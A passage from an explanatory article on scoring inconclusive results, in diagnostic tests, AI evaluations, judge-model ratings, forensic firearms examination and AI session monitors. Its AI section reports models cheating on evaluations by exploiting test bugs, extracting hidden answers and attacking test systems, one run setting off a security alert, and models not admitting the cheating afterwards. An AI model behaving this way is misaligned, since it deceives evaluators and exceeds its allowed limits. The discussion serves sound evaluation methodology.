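Ma and colleagues also reanalysed the 26 coronary studies with a statistical model of their own. The table gives their estimates.

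| Unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% | 78.9% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% | 88.4% |
| Counted as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| Treated as missing in the model | 98.0% | 87.5% | 87.8% |

The first and last rows are almost identical, but this doesn't confirm that leaving scans out was right. The model's sensitivity and specificity depend on the same assumption as leaving scans out, that unreadable scans would have been correct as often as readable ones from patients with the same diagnosis. The model does correct the predictive values, because it keeps every patient when estimating how common the disease is. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that combining sensitivity and specificity with the disease's frequency, estimated from all the patients,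 gives the same correction more simply.

Defenders of intention to diagnose reply that it is meant to be pessimistic. Pavlou and colleagues recommend it to avoid overestimating a test, and Stahlmann and colleagues accept that it is biased but note that it provides a lower bound. A later analysis of coronary scans, *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, calls it a worst-case scenario. Used this way, it can make a favourable finding more convincing. In *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing*, CT still outperformed an exercise test and another type of heart scan even though the method had lowered CT's scores. Most of the unreadable scans in that analysis came from older scanners, so the penalty would probably be smaller today.

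Both sides have a point, because they are measuring different things. If a second scan would usually be readable, the patient should care about the accuracy of readable scans. If calcium will spoil the second scan too, that figure describes a scan the patient can't have. Intention to diagnose measures how often one scan gives a correct, definite answer, and it is an unbiased measure of that.

However, intention to diagnose poorly predicts what would happen if doctors had to act on the inconclusive scans, because it counts every one as an error. A doctor could reliably get them all wrong only by knowing the true answers and choosing the opposite. If doctors tossed a coin for each of the 111 bladder patients with inconclusive scans, sensitivity would average 91.2% and specificity 91.4%, both higher than under intention to diagnose.

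In *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers decide before a study begins which question they are asking. In their invented example, 24 of 40 patients with lung cancer cough during a CT scan. Sensitivity is 70% if the radiologist's reading stands despite the coughing, 90% if coughing counts as a positive result, and 30% if it counts as an error.

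They also suggest handling an inconclusive result according to its cause. A patient who stops the scan because of shortness of breath may be more likely to have cancer, so researchers could count that as a positive result. A patient who stops because of claustrophobia is probably no more likely to have it, so researchers could estimate what the scan would have shown. Fierenz and colleagues add that such an estimate is useful only if an uninterrupted scan is realistically possible.

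### Reporting a range

Researchers can avoid choosing a single treatment by reporting the lowest and highest values that the data allow. The lowest sensitivity comes from counting every inconclusive result among sick people as a miss, and the highest from counting every one as a detection. If *a* sick people test positive, *c* test negative and *u* have inconclusive results,

lowest sensitivity = *a* / (*a* + *c* + *u*)

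highest sensitivity = (*a* + *u*) / (*a* + *c* + *u*).

For the bladder scans, the range is 130/148 to 140/148, or 88% to 95%. Among people without cancer, the same calculation gives a specificity of 497/599 to 598/599, or 83% to nearly 100%. The width of each range is the share of that group with inconclusive results, here 7 and 17 percentage points. A larger study would not narrow either range unless that share fell.

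Counting all inconclusive scans as positive gives the highest sensitivity but the lowest specificity, and counting them all as negative does the reverse. To reach the highest value of both, the hospital would need a second test that correctly sorted all 111 patients.

These ranges do not include the uncertainty from the limited number of patients. With only 148 cancer cases, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest sensitivity extends down to about 82%, and the interval for the highest extends up to about 97%. A cautious report would also give that wider range.

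For the invented monitor of agent sessions, sensitivity ranges from 80% to 92% and specificity from 94.9% to 99.8%. If a rival monitor decides every one of the same sessions and has a sensitivity of 85%, the data don't show which monitor detects more harm. A rival with a sensitivity of 95% would detect more even if the first monitor had been right about every undecided session. When both monitors leave sessions undecided, a buyer should compare the worst case for one with the best case for the other, because comparing the two worst cases can rank the wrong monitor first.

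The choice affects the monitor's predictive value more. This value is 80% for the flags alone, but it falls to 16% (92/592) if the operators also treat the 492 undecided sessions as flags.

### What it takes to narrow the range

To get a narrower range or a single figure, researchers must assume something about the inconclusive cases. A modest assumption may be enough. For example, assuming that at least half of the 10 inconclusive scans from cancer patients would have been read as positive raises the lowest possible sensitivity from 88% to 91%. Readers who doubt the assumption can use the wider range.

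Imputation means filling in missing results with estimates. The simplest methods fill in one value for each patient, sometimes by copying the result of another patient with the same diagnosis. They then treat the estimates as real observations, which makes the final figures look more precise than they are. Multiple imputation uses a statistical model to predict each missing result from other information, such as age and diagnosis. It fills in the gaps several times with some random variation and combines the estimates, so the final figures reflect the uncertainty about the missing results.

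Other information about the people tested can help correct for inconclusive results. Suppose 50 older and 50 younger people have a disease, and a test that always gave a result would detect it in 30 of the older people and 45 of the younger ones, a sensitivity of 75%. The test is inconclusive for a random half of the older people, and it detects the disease in 15 of the remaining 25. Leaving out the inconclusive results gives a sensitivity of 60 out of 75, or 80%. Researchers who know everyone's age can correct this by counting each remaining older person twice, which brings the figure back to 75%. This method is called inverse probability weighting.

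The correction works only if the older people with failed tests resemble the older people with successful ones. Most of these methods assume that the chance of a missing result depends only on information the researchers recorded. Statisticians call such results "missing at random". The name is confusing, because age or diagnosis may strongly affect whose results are missing. If the chance also depends on the unseen result, the results are "missing not at random".

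Other methods need further assumptions. Some Bayesian methods rely on prior estimates of the test's accuracy, which can dominate the result in a small study. Latent class models are useful when the reference standard is unreliable. They estimate who has the disease from the pattern of agreement among several tests, usually at least three. According to Stahlmann and colleagues, these models can overestimate accuracy if they don't account for different tests tending to make the same mistakes.

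*Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test* (Juljugin, Stahlmann and Zapf, 2026) tested seven methods in 729 simulated situations, which varied in the number of patients, the frequency of the disease, the accuracy of the test, and the share and pattern of missing results. When results were missing at random, meaning that whether a result was missing depended only on observed data, multiple imputation gave nearly unbiased estimates. Leaving out patients with missing results gave biased estimates, and the bias grew as more results were missing.

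This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, who concluded that leaving results out is safe under the same condition, but in their simulations only the diagnosis affected which results were missing. Juljugin and colleagues also let three other patient characteristics affect which results were missing, and these were correlated with the test result, as age is in the example above. The advice from Ma and colleagues therefore holds only when the diagnosis is the only link between whether a result is missing and what it would have been.

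When a result's chance of being missing depended on its unseen value, all seven methods were substantially biased. The bias was fairly small when 10% of the results were missing and became severe at higher shares. Multiple imputation did slightly better than the other methods but was still biased. Researchers cannot establish from the data alone that results are missing for this reason.

Imputation also makes more sense for invalid results than for valid ones. A scan that failed because of a power cut would have produced a result if the power had stayed on. A BNP level of 300 is in the inconclusive range for heart failure, but the result isn't missing. Filling in "positive" or "negative" for that patient means guessing what a doctor would say if "inconclusive" were not allowed. Researchers who need that answer can ask doctors to choose and compare their choices with the reference standard.

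## Inconclusive runs and forced ratings in AI evaluations

AI evaluators also have to decide how to count results they cannot interpret, and the choice can matter far more than it did for the bladder scans. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the length of task it could handle. The same set of runs gave estimates of about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending only on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

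### Three estimates from one set of runs

METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon. The curve that METR fits to a model's passes and failures has the form

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance is one half.

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, though it noted that the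 wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate.

| Runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

METR's standard method is to count these runs as failures. This assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, but a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do. It also gives a figure far outside the range METR can measure, since none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time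 work.

Long tasks are informative because a strong model passes most of the short ones, so short tasks do little to determine the shape of the curve. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its runs at eight-hour tasks. A curve with β = 1 gives a time horizon of 32 hours, and a curve with β = 0.5 gives 128 hours. The two curves predict similar success rates on one-hour tasks (97% and 92%) but differ more on 24-hour tasks (57% and 70%). An evaluator who has lost the results from the 24-hour tasks must tell the curves apart by the small difference on one-hour tasks.

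Counting every doubtful run as a failure gives the lowest possible figure for a simple success rate, but not always for an estimate based on a fitted curve. In a separate analysis, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the better results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper. Counting a cheating run on a very short task as a failure could therefore raise the estimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating runs as failures gave the lowest of the three figures, but even that figure may be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

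METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are weaker evidence than a sound measurement, because the scores came from OpenAI, the model's developer, and the trend can be used to predict how capable a typical new model will be but not to detect an unusual one. The estimate of 11.3 hours fits METR's conclusion, since it is close to the earlier estimate for Opus 4.6, but an estimate of 270 hours would not. OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication, though METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions.

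Cheating had already distorted METR's results for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that the model had cheated in some of its successful runs. The treatment of cheating made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, changing the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

### How to score a run with cheating

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found cheating in every model it has checked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers tests in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers. Because the tests require hacking, AISI counts an action as cheating only if it is outside the task's scope or breaks the task's explicit rules. Examples are searching the internet for the solution and attacking the computer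 that runs the test. AISI does not use the term to imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

AISI used a language model to read the full record of each run and label any cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates for five models, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

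Before AISI publishes a capability result, its staff read transcripts to check that cheating has not inflated the score. They do not specify whether they count a run with cheating as a failure or exclude it. At these rates, that choice changes the score by several percentage points. If GPT-5.4 had found the flag without cheating in half of its other 408 runs, its success rate would be 43% with the cheating runs counted as failures and 50% with them excluded.

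*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests that evaluators can find and discard the runs in which a model cheated if there are few of them. If cheating is common, they might instead have a judge model check each run for broken rules and automatically mark offending runs as failures. CAISI wants to ensure that a model cannot raise its score by ignoring the rules.

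Discarding runs can reward cheating in this way. Suppose a model can honestly solve 60 of 100 tasks and cheats on 30 of the 40 it cannot solve. Leaving out those 30 gives a score of 60/70, or 86%, while counting them as failures gives the correct 60%. If the model instead cheats on 30 tasks at random, including 18 it could have solved, leaving them out gives 42/70, the correct 60%, while counting them as failures gives only 42%. Evaluators can find out which score is closer to the truth by closing the loophole and running the same tasks again.

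Evaluators may also disagree about whether a run involved cheating. CAISI found that some of its instructions had been unclear. In Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it had not told models not to look up solutions online. In CVE-Bench, where models exploit known software flaws, it had forbidden them to look up any additional information, so a model that downloaded the program's source code broke the written rule, even though CAISI considered this reasonable. When CAISI rewrote its instructions, its automated reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

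Asking the model does not settle such cases. When AISI asked models about runs in which they had attempted to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge it and described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

A run that doesn't measure ability can still give a clear result about behaviour. AISI once set up a hacking task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve, so the model's failure was not a valid measure of its skill. But the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. The run therefore clearly showed that the model did not stay within its limits.

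METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. Since OpenAI and METR had caught the cheating, METR thought they would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of detected cheating can therefore also be inconclusive.

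### Refused and crashed runs

Runs in which a model never attempts the task can count as ordinary failures. In an earlier study, AISI used the evaluation framework Inspect to test nine anonymised models on 71 hacking tasks, with ten runs per model on each task, and reviewed all 6,390 transcripts. The main score was the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of its ten runs.

One of the models, B4, refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually entered this sentence into the tool for submitting flags, so the software treated those refusals as wrong answers. B4 used that tool 60,000 times across 710 attempts. AISI called this a serious fault in its results and concluded that it could not say whether B4 was able to solve tasks it had not attempted.

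The effect of refusals on such a score depends on how they are spread across tasks. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task each time it tries. If it tries ten times, it has a 65% chance of solving the task at least once. Now suppose it refuses 30% of its attempts. If it refuses three of the ten attempts at every task, the chance falls to 52%. If it refuses all ten attempts at 30% of the tasks, it will solve about 46% of the tasks overall. In the second case, excluding the refused tasks brings the score back to 65%, but only if they are no harder than the others.

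Three other models started some tasks and then gave up, claiming that the task was impossible, asking the user for help or giving the user instructions. A model may give up because of a real limit in its abilities, in which case the run is a fair failure, or because the evaluation was poorly set up. AISI thought that different prompts might have led some of these models to use their tools more often.

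A crashed run has no score, so the evaluators must decide whether to count it in the denominator. If 100 runs start, 10 crash and 45 succeed, the success rate is 45% of the runs started but 50% of the runs scored. Using only the scored runs would be fair if every run were equally likely to crash, but longer runs are more likely to crash. If a server has a 2% chance of failing in any hour, it will interrupt 2% of one-hour runs and 18% of ten-hour runs. Long tasks also tend to be harder, so dropping the crashed runs would usually make the average score too high. Restarting them, as METR does, avoids this problem if the new run finishes.

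METR's time-horizon curve uses the model's success rate on each task. A task's weight depends on how many similar tasks are in the collection, not on how many runs the model completed. A task with one usable run therefore counts as much as a task with eight, although one run gives a much less reliable success rate. A task with no usable runs is excluded.

### When raters have to choose

Uncertainty can also be lost before anyone calculates a score. When evaluators check a judge model against human ratings, they often use a forced choice, which requires each rater to pick one answer. A rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a sarcastic reply still has to choose. Some will give the writer the benefit of the doubt and pick "not toxic", while others will pick "toxic" to be cautious. The recorded rating then depends on how the rater settles doubt as well as on the reply.

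*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) compares forced choice with a format in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable. The choice of format can reverse a decision. Suppose 100 people rate the sarcastic reply under forced choice, and 30 choose "toxic" and 70 choose "not toxic". If none of the 70 would also have accepted "toxic", 30% of the raters consider that label reasonable. If 21 of them would have, the share is 51%. A platform that hides replies most raters think could reasonably be called toxic should show this reply in the first case and hide it in the second, but the forced ratings are the same in both.

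More raters would not solve this problem. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced ratings show which answers people find reasonable only if there is a separate option for each combination of reasonable answers. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. Without that option, infinitely many patterns of opinion could produce the same forced ratings.

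Forcing raters to choose can lead evaluators to pick the wrong judge model. Suppose 40 of 100 transcripts are clearly harmful, 40 are clearly harmless, and 20 could reasonably be called either. Human raters who must choose call all 20 ambiguous transcripts harmless. Judge A agrees with the human ratings on all 100 transcripts. Judge B calls the 20 ambiguous transcripts harmful and also wrongly flags 5 of the harmless ones, so it agrees on only 75. An evaluator would therefore choose Judge A. But if the operators want to block everything that a reasonable reader could call harmful, Judge A is right on 80 transcripts and Judge B on 95. Judge A would be the better choice only if the operators wanted to block just the clearly harmful transcripts.

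Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks, including ratings of toxicity, fluency and factual consistency, with nine commercial language models as judges. They considered using judges to decide which outputs to suppress and to estimate how common a property is among a model's outputs. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with the "every reasonable answer" format. In a test on summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

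The 31% figure is a maximum, and in some tasks both methods picked the same judge. The researchers lacked human ratings in the "every reasonable answer" format for these tasks, so they had to assume how often a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They varied that share over the range they had measured in the judge models. With the best of the forced-choice measures, the loss stayed small until the assumed share reached about 20 to 30%. The judges included models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the size of the effect may differ for current models. The example of Judges A and B still applies to newer judges, because a more capable judge still has to settle ambiguous cases one way or the other.

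Evaluators who already have many forced ratings do not need to collect them all again. Guerdan and colleagues found that having raters answer just 100 items in both formats, picking one answer and selecting every reasonable answer, was enough to estimate how they choose when in doubt. Correcting for this worked almost as well as having the full information. A small sample is useful because selecting every reasonable answer may take raters more effort than picking one.

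### Judges that may leave a question open

Judge models differ greatly in how often they accept more than one answer. Guerdan and colleagues had each judge rate every item ten times in both formats. On the fluency task, a judge that had chosen the negative answer had a chance of about 10% to 53% of also accepting the positive one, depending on the model. If evaluators sent all such cases to a human reviewer, the judge with the highest rate would refer about five times as large a share of its negative ratings as the judge with the lowest.

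These rates don't show which judge was right. The judge with the lower rate might overlook real ambiguity, and the judge with the higher rate might accept a second answer too readily. To find out, evaluators would need people to rate the same texts in the same format. They would also need to compare the answers on each text, not just the overall rates, because a judge could use the open answer about as often as people do but on the wrong texts.

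Selecting two answers also differs from choosing "unsure", which a rater may do because the text supports both answers, because half of it is missing, or because they don't understand the question. Guerdan and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by defining "maybe" as the answer for items where both yes and no are reasonable. Evaluators can also tell a judge how to settle doubt, as Heidari and colleagues did. This makes the ratings more consistent, but doubtful cases then look the same as clear ones.

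Evaluators can also identify doubtful cases without asking a judge to report uncertainty. CAISI has several models review each transcript independently and combines their scores, which gives a graded measure of confidence instead of a yes or no. While developing this system, CAISI used transcripts on which the reviewers disagreed to find and rewrite unclear rules. Checking for disagreement will miss some ambiguous transcripts, though, because reviewers that resolve the ambiguity in the same way will agree.

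## Does an inconclusive answer count as an error?

If raters may answer "inconclusive", evaluators need a rule for scoring those answers. Forensic scientists have argued about such a rule since about 2019, especially for comparing bullets and cartridge cases. A gun leaves marks on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires. An examiner compares the marks on two items under a microscope and usually gives one of three answers: identification (the same gun fired both), elimination (different guns fired them) or inconclusive. In 1993 the US Supreme Court named error rates among the factors judges may consider when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence, so the scoring rule can affect what a jury hears.

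### The FBI and Ames Laboratory study

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports a large study by the FBI and Ames Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The participants were 173 volunteer examiners who knew they were in a study. In each comparison, they judged whether one questioned item came from the same gun as two reference items. On average, a third of the comparisons were true matches. To make the task hard, the researchers used steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly, and mostly consecutively made guns, whose marks can look alike.

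The examiners made 8,640 comparisons, and half of these were of bullets. The table shows the bullet results, excluding 73 comparisons that examiners called unsuitable or did not record properly.

| Answer | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,076 | 20 |
| Inconclusive | 288 | 1,861 |
| Elimination | 41 | 961 |
| Total | 1,405 | 2,842 |

Examiners answered "inconclusive" for 20.5% of the matching bullets and 65.5% of the nonmatching ones, so the error rates depend almost entirely on how those answers are scored.

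| Inconclusive answers | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 20/2,842 = 0.7% | 41/1,405 = 2.9% |
| Left out | 20/981 = 2.0% | 41/1,117 = 3.7% |
| Counted as wrong | 1,881/2,842 = 66.2% | 329/1,405 = 23.4% |

Monson and colleagues published rates close to those in the first row, 0.66% and 2.87%, after adjusting for differences between examiners.

### The case that it is never an error

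Monson and colleagues argue that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has said nothing about which gun fired the bullet, so the answer can't be false. Bullets from crime scenes may be too corroded, dirty or crushed for any examiner to find enough detail. Adding the inconclusive answers to the false identifications would also mislead a jury. Examiners blamed the wrong gun in fewer than 1 in 100 nonmatching comparisons, but a combined false-positive rate of 66% sounds as if they did so two times out of three.

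Biedermann and colleagues (2019), in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?*, add that "inconclusive" is as definite a decision as identification or exclusion. It may also be the best decision when a false identification could send an innocent person to prison.

These are good reasons not to call the answer an error, but they don't justify the published rates, which keep inconclusive answers in the denominator, so each one lowers the false-positive rate as much as a correct elimination does. An examiner who makes one false identification in 10 nonmatching comparisons has a rate of 10%. If the examiner answers "inconclusive" on 90 more such comparisons, the rate falls to 1%. Maria Cuellar, a statistician quoted in Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), compares this to giving a student credit for writing "inconclusive" on an exam.

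### The case that it is an error when the marks were clear enough

Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, and Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist, proposed in 2020 that an inconclusive answer should count as an error if the evidence was good enough for a definite one. A panel of experts, or the majority of participants in a study, would decide whether the evidence in each comparison was good enough.

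*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes an example in their favour, a 2023 test that Collaborative Testing Services sold to crime laboratories. About 280 examiners compared four bullets with bullets from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. One of the four came from a different type of gun, with visibly different grooves in its barrel. Of the 279 examiners who gave an answer for this bullet, 275 eliminated it and three called it inconclusive. Since almost everyone saw the difference, the three inconclusive answers were probably due to the examiners rather than the bullet.

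The other three bullets show how hard the rule is to apply. Examiners called them inconclusive 48% of the time, eliminated them 32% of the time and wrongly identified them 19% of the time. The company accepted both "elimination" and "inconclusive" as correct, because "inconclusive" was the most common answer. The Association of Firearm and Toolmark Examiners (AFTE), the main professional body, later investigated, and its committee wrote that laboratories should not always accept inconclusive answers but gave no criteria for rejecting them. One committee member had bought two copies of the test and found that only one had bullets with adequate marks. An inconclusive answer could therefore be justified for an examiner who received one copy and overcautious for an examiner who received the other.

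A majority of examiners can be wrong. Monson and colleagues cite a palm print study with 45 cases in which an examiner identified a print that the consensus had excluded. The consensus was wrong in 36 of them.

Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, avoid judging each answer separately. Suppose eight examiners judge the same four items and a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. If two examiners call everything inconclusive and the other six never do, the examiners explain the result. If all eight call the same item inconclusive, the item explains it. For cases in between, Luby and Kadane measure how much the inconclusive rate varies from examiner to examiner and from item to item. They then calculate

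share due to examiners = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance).

In the FBI and Ames bullet data, some examiners never answered "inconclusive" and others gave that answer more than 90% of the time. But they saw different bullets, so Luby and Kadane also fitted a statistical model that accounts for which examiners judged which bullets. The model cannot detect caution that all examiners share. If everyone were equally reluctant to judge a certain kind of bullet, the model would attribute their inconclusive answers to the bullets rather than to their caution.

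### The case that it is neither right nor wrong

Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler argued in 2021 that an inconclusive answer is a statement about the evidence, not about which gun it came from, so researchers should score it as neither correct nor incorrect. In *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas re-examined several earlier firearms studies and found that inconclusive rates differed starkly between regions with different training and reporting norms. In some regions, examiners answered "inconclusive" notably more often when the items came from different guns than when they came from the same gun.

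This imbalance matters to a defendant because it means an inconclusive answer is evidence that the gun was not the one used. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern among 228 examiners. It proposed reporting a likelihood ratio for every answer, so that no one has to decide whether an inconclusive answer is an error.

For the FBI and Ames bullets, the ratio is about 109 for an identification, 0.09 for an elimination and 0.31 for an inconclusive answer. The AFTE scale divides inconclusive answers into three grades, and the study's counts give a separate ratio for each.

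| Grade | Meaning | Same gun | Different guns | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Some agreement in the fine marks, but too little to identify | 127 | 268 | 0.96 |
| B | Neither agreement nor disagreement | 125 | 848 | 0.30 |
| C | Some disagreement, but too little to eliminate | 36 | 745 | 0.10 |

Grade A was indeterminate in this study, even though it is defined as leaning towards a match. Grade C was almost as strong evidence of different guns as an elimination. A jury that heard only "inconclusive" would miss the difference between the two grades.

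The ratios may not hold for other guns or other kinds of evidence. In a fingerprint study that Luby and Kadane analysed, answers other than identification or exclusion were 2.2 times as likely when both prints came from the same finger, so such an answer was weak evidence against the suspect.

### Separating the examiner from the method

In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024), Swofford, Lund and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology think much of the dispute comes from describing three possible answers with two error rates. They imagine one method that always answers "inconclusive" and another that is always right. Both have false-positive and false-negative rates of zero, but only the second is useful. They therefore want researchers to publish the full table of answers for matching and nonmatching items. The table shows the method's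 performance, meaning how well its answers separate matches from nonmatches. They treat whether an examiner followed the method's rules as a separate matter, which they call conformance.

Laboratory policy shows why the distinction is useful. Some laboratories forbid examiners to eliminate a gun based on differences in the fine marks. Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022), in *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, asked 79 examiners how often they reached each conclusion in real cases. The median share of inconclusive answers was 40% in laboratories with such a ban and 20% in the others. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" because of the ban has followed the rules, but the rules perform badly because they give an innocent gun owner little chance of a clear result.

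An error rate can understate or overstate this problem, depending on how inconclusive answers are counted. Luby and Kadane separately analyzed examiners in the FBI and Ames study who had never eliminated a gun on the basis of fine marks. Their false-positive rate for bullets was 0.4% when inconclusive answers were counted as correct and 100% when they were excluded. The second rate was so high because these examiners never eliminated anything, so their only definite answers about nonmatching bullets were false matches.

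An inconclusive answer can follow the rules and still be unhelpful, and separating these two questions settles much of the argument. But when the rules are vague, it is hard to check whether an examiner followed them. AFTE's scale requires "sufficient" agreement without giving a measure of it, and Scurich and Albright cite an analysis that found examiners applied the scale's categories inconsistently.

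### Inconclusive as an escape

Dror and the fingerprint expert Glenn Langenburg had warned in 2019 that "inconclusive" can become an easy way to avoid difficult decisions. Suppose an examiner judges 80 clear pairs of bullets and 20 hard ones, making one mistake on the clear pairs and five on the hard ones, for an error rate of 6%. If the examiner answers "inconclusive" for all the hard pairs, the rate falls to about 1%, whether or not those pairs stay in the denominator. The examiner is no more skilled than before and has withheld 15 correct answers to avoid five wrong ones. That trade-off may be sensible in a murder case, but the error rate alone does not show that the examiner made it.

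*How to make better forensic decisions* explains the problem using signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from the threshold at which they are willing to answer. An examiner with an inconclusive option has two thresholds, one for identification and one for elimination. Moving them apart removes the hardest comparisons from the accuracy figures. Scurich and Albright propose that examiners instead rate their confidence in every judgement during tests, so that researchers could estimate skill separately from caution.

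Removing the inconclusive option without such ratings can cause errors. One examiner in the 2023 test wrongly believed that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers, and so reported the nearest definite conclusion. AFTE's committee found that such misunderstandings had led some examiners to guess, which contributed to the false identifications.

### Do examiners answer differently in a test?

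If examiners answered "inconclusive" to protect their scores, they would presumably do so more often when they knew they were being scored. They reported a median of 20% inconclusive answers in real cases, compared with 51% for bullets in the FBI and Ames study. But they gave the 20% figure from memory, and the study's bullets were unusually difficult. Most were also nonmatching, while examiners reported identifications in a median of 65% of their casework.

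More direct evidence comes from the Houston Forensic Science Center, which has slipped mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work since 2015. Examiners know this happens but not which cases are mock. An examiner who spots one wins a gift card, and an examiner who mistakes a real case for a test pays the laboratory's director a dollar. Three of the 11 examiners recognised some of the mock cases, including one who noticed that a gun smelled too old for its supposed history.

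Scurich worked with the laboratory to analyse these cases in *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025). According to Undark, examiners who had recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". The finding fits the idea that examiners use "inconclusive" as an escape, but it comes from a few examiners in one laboratory, and the cases they recognised may have been harder to judge. Other researchers, including Guyll, dispute the conclusions, and in March 2026 Undark reported that the journal had begun investigating concerns about the paper.

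### Abstention in AI monitoring

The seller of an AI monitor can improve the monitor's figures in the same way as the cautious examiner. In the invented example of 10,000 agent sessions, the monitor's sensitivity among definite answers is 80/88, or 91%. Suppose the seller makes the monitor more cautious, so that it answers "cannot determine" for 1,000 of the sessions it used to clear, including 6 of the 8 harmful ones. Sensitivity among definite answers rises to 80/82, or 98%, but the monitor still flags only 80 harmful sessions, and its operators now have 1,492 undecided sessions instead of 492. Human evaluators have a similar incentive if people blame them for wrong answers but not for missing ones.

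The person or AI system being examined can also cause inconclusive results. Monson and colleagues note that people sometimes sand or grind a gun to hide the marks it would leave. Similarly, an AI system's behaviour can affect whether a test or monitor gives a conclusive result. Evaluators therefore can't assume that inconclusive results occur at random.

The link between an inconclusive result and harm may also change over time. If "cannot determine" occurred in 24 of the 100 harmful sessions instead of 12, and remained as common among harmless ones, the share of undecided sessions that are harmful would rise from 2.4% to 4.8%. An operator who still relied on the old figure would underestimate the risk by half.

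### Checks on the third answer

The simplest check is to publish coverage with the error rates. When the seller made the monitor more cautious, coverage fell from 95% to 85%, and the lowest possible sensitivity stayed at 80%. A buyer who saw those two figures would know that the monitor had not become better at finding harm. But coverage alone is a poor target, because a monitor can reach 100% by guessing.

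An operator can check whether abstentions are reasonable by mixing in cases with known answers, as Houston does. Whoever builds a case knows how much evidence it contains, which partly solves the problem of deciding when a definite answer was possible. The operator could plant some sessions with plain evidence of harm, where "cannot determine" would be a mistake, and others that lack the decisive evidence, where it would be correct. Planted cases must resemble real ones, which has been difficult even for Houston. Its staff are still working out how to make test bullets look as if they had passed through a person and hit a wall.

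Operators can also have other reviewers judge a random sample of the undecided cases. The reviewers should not know the first answer, so the operator should mix the undecided cases with decided ones. Scurich and Albright describe a European study of firearms casework in which the odds that a second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second did not know the first's conclusion. The true answers were unknown, so the study could not show whether hiding the first conclusion made the final ones more accurate.

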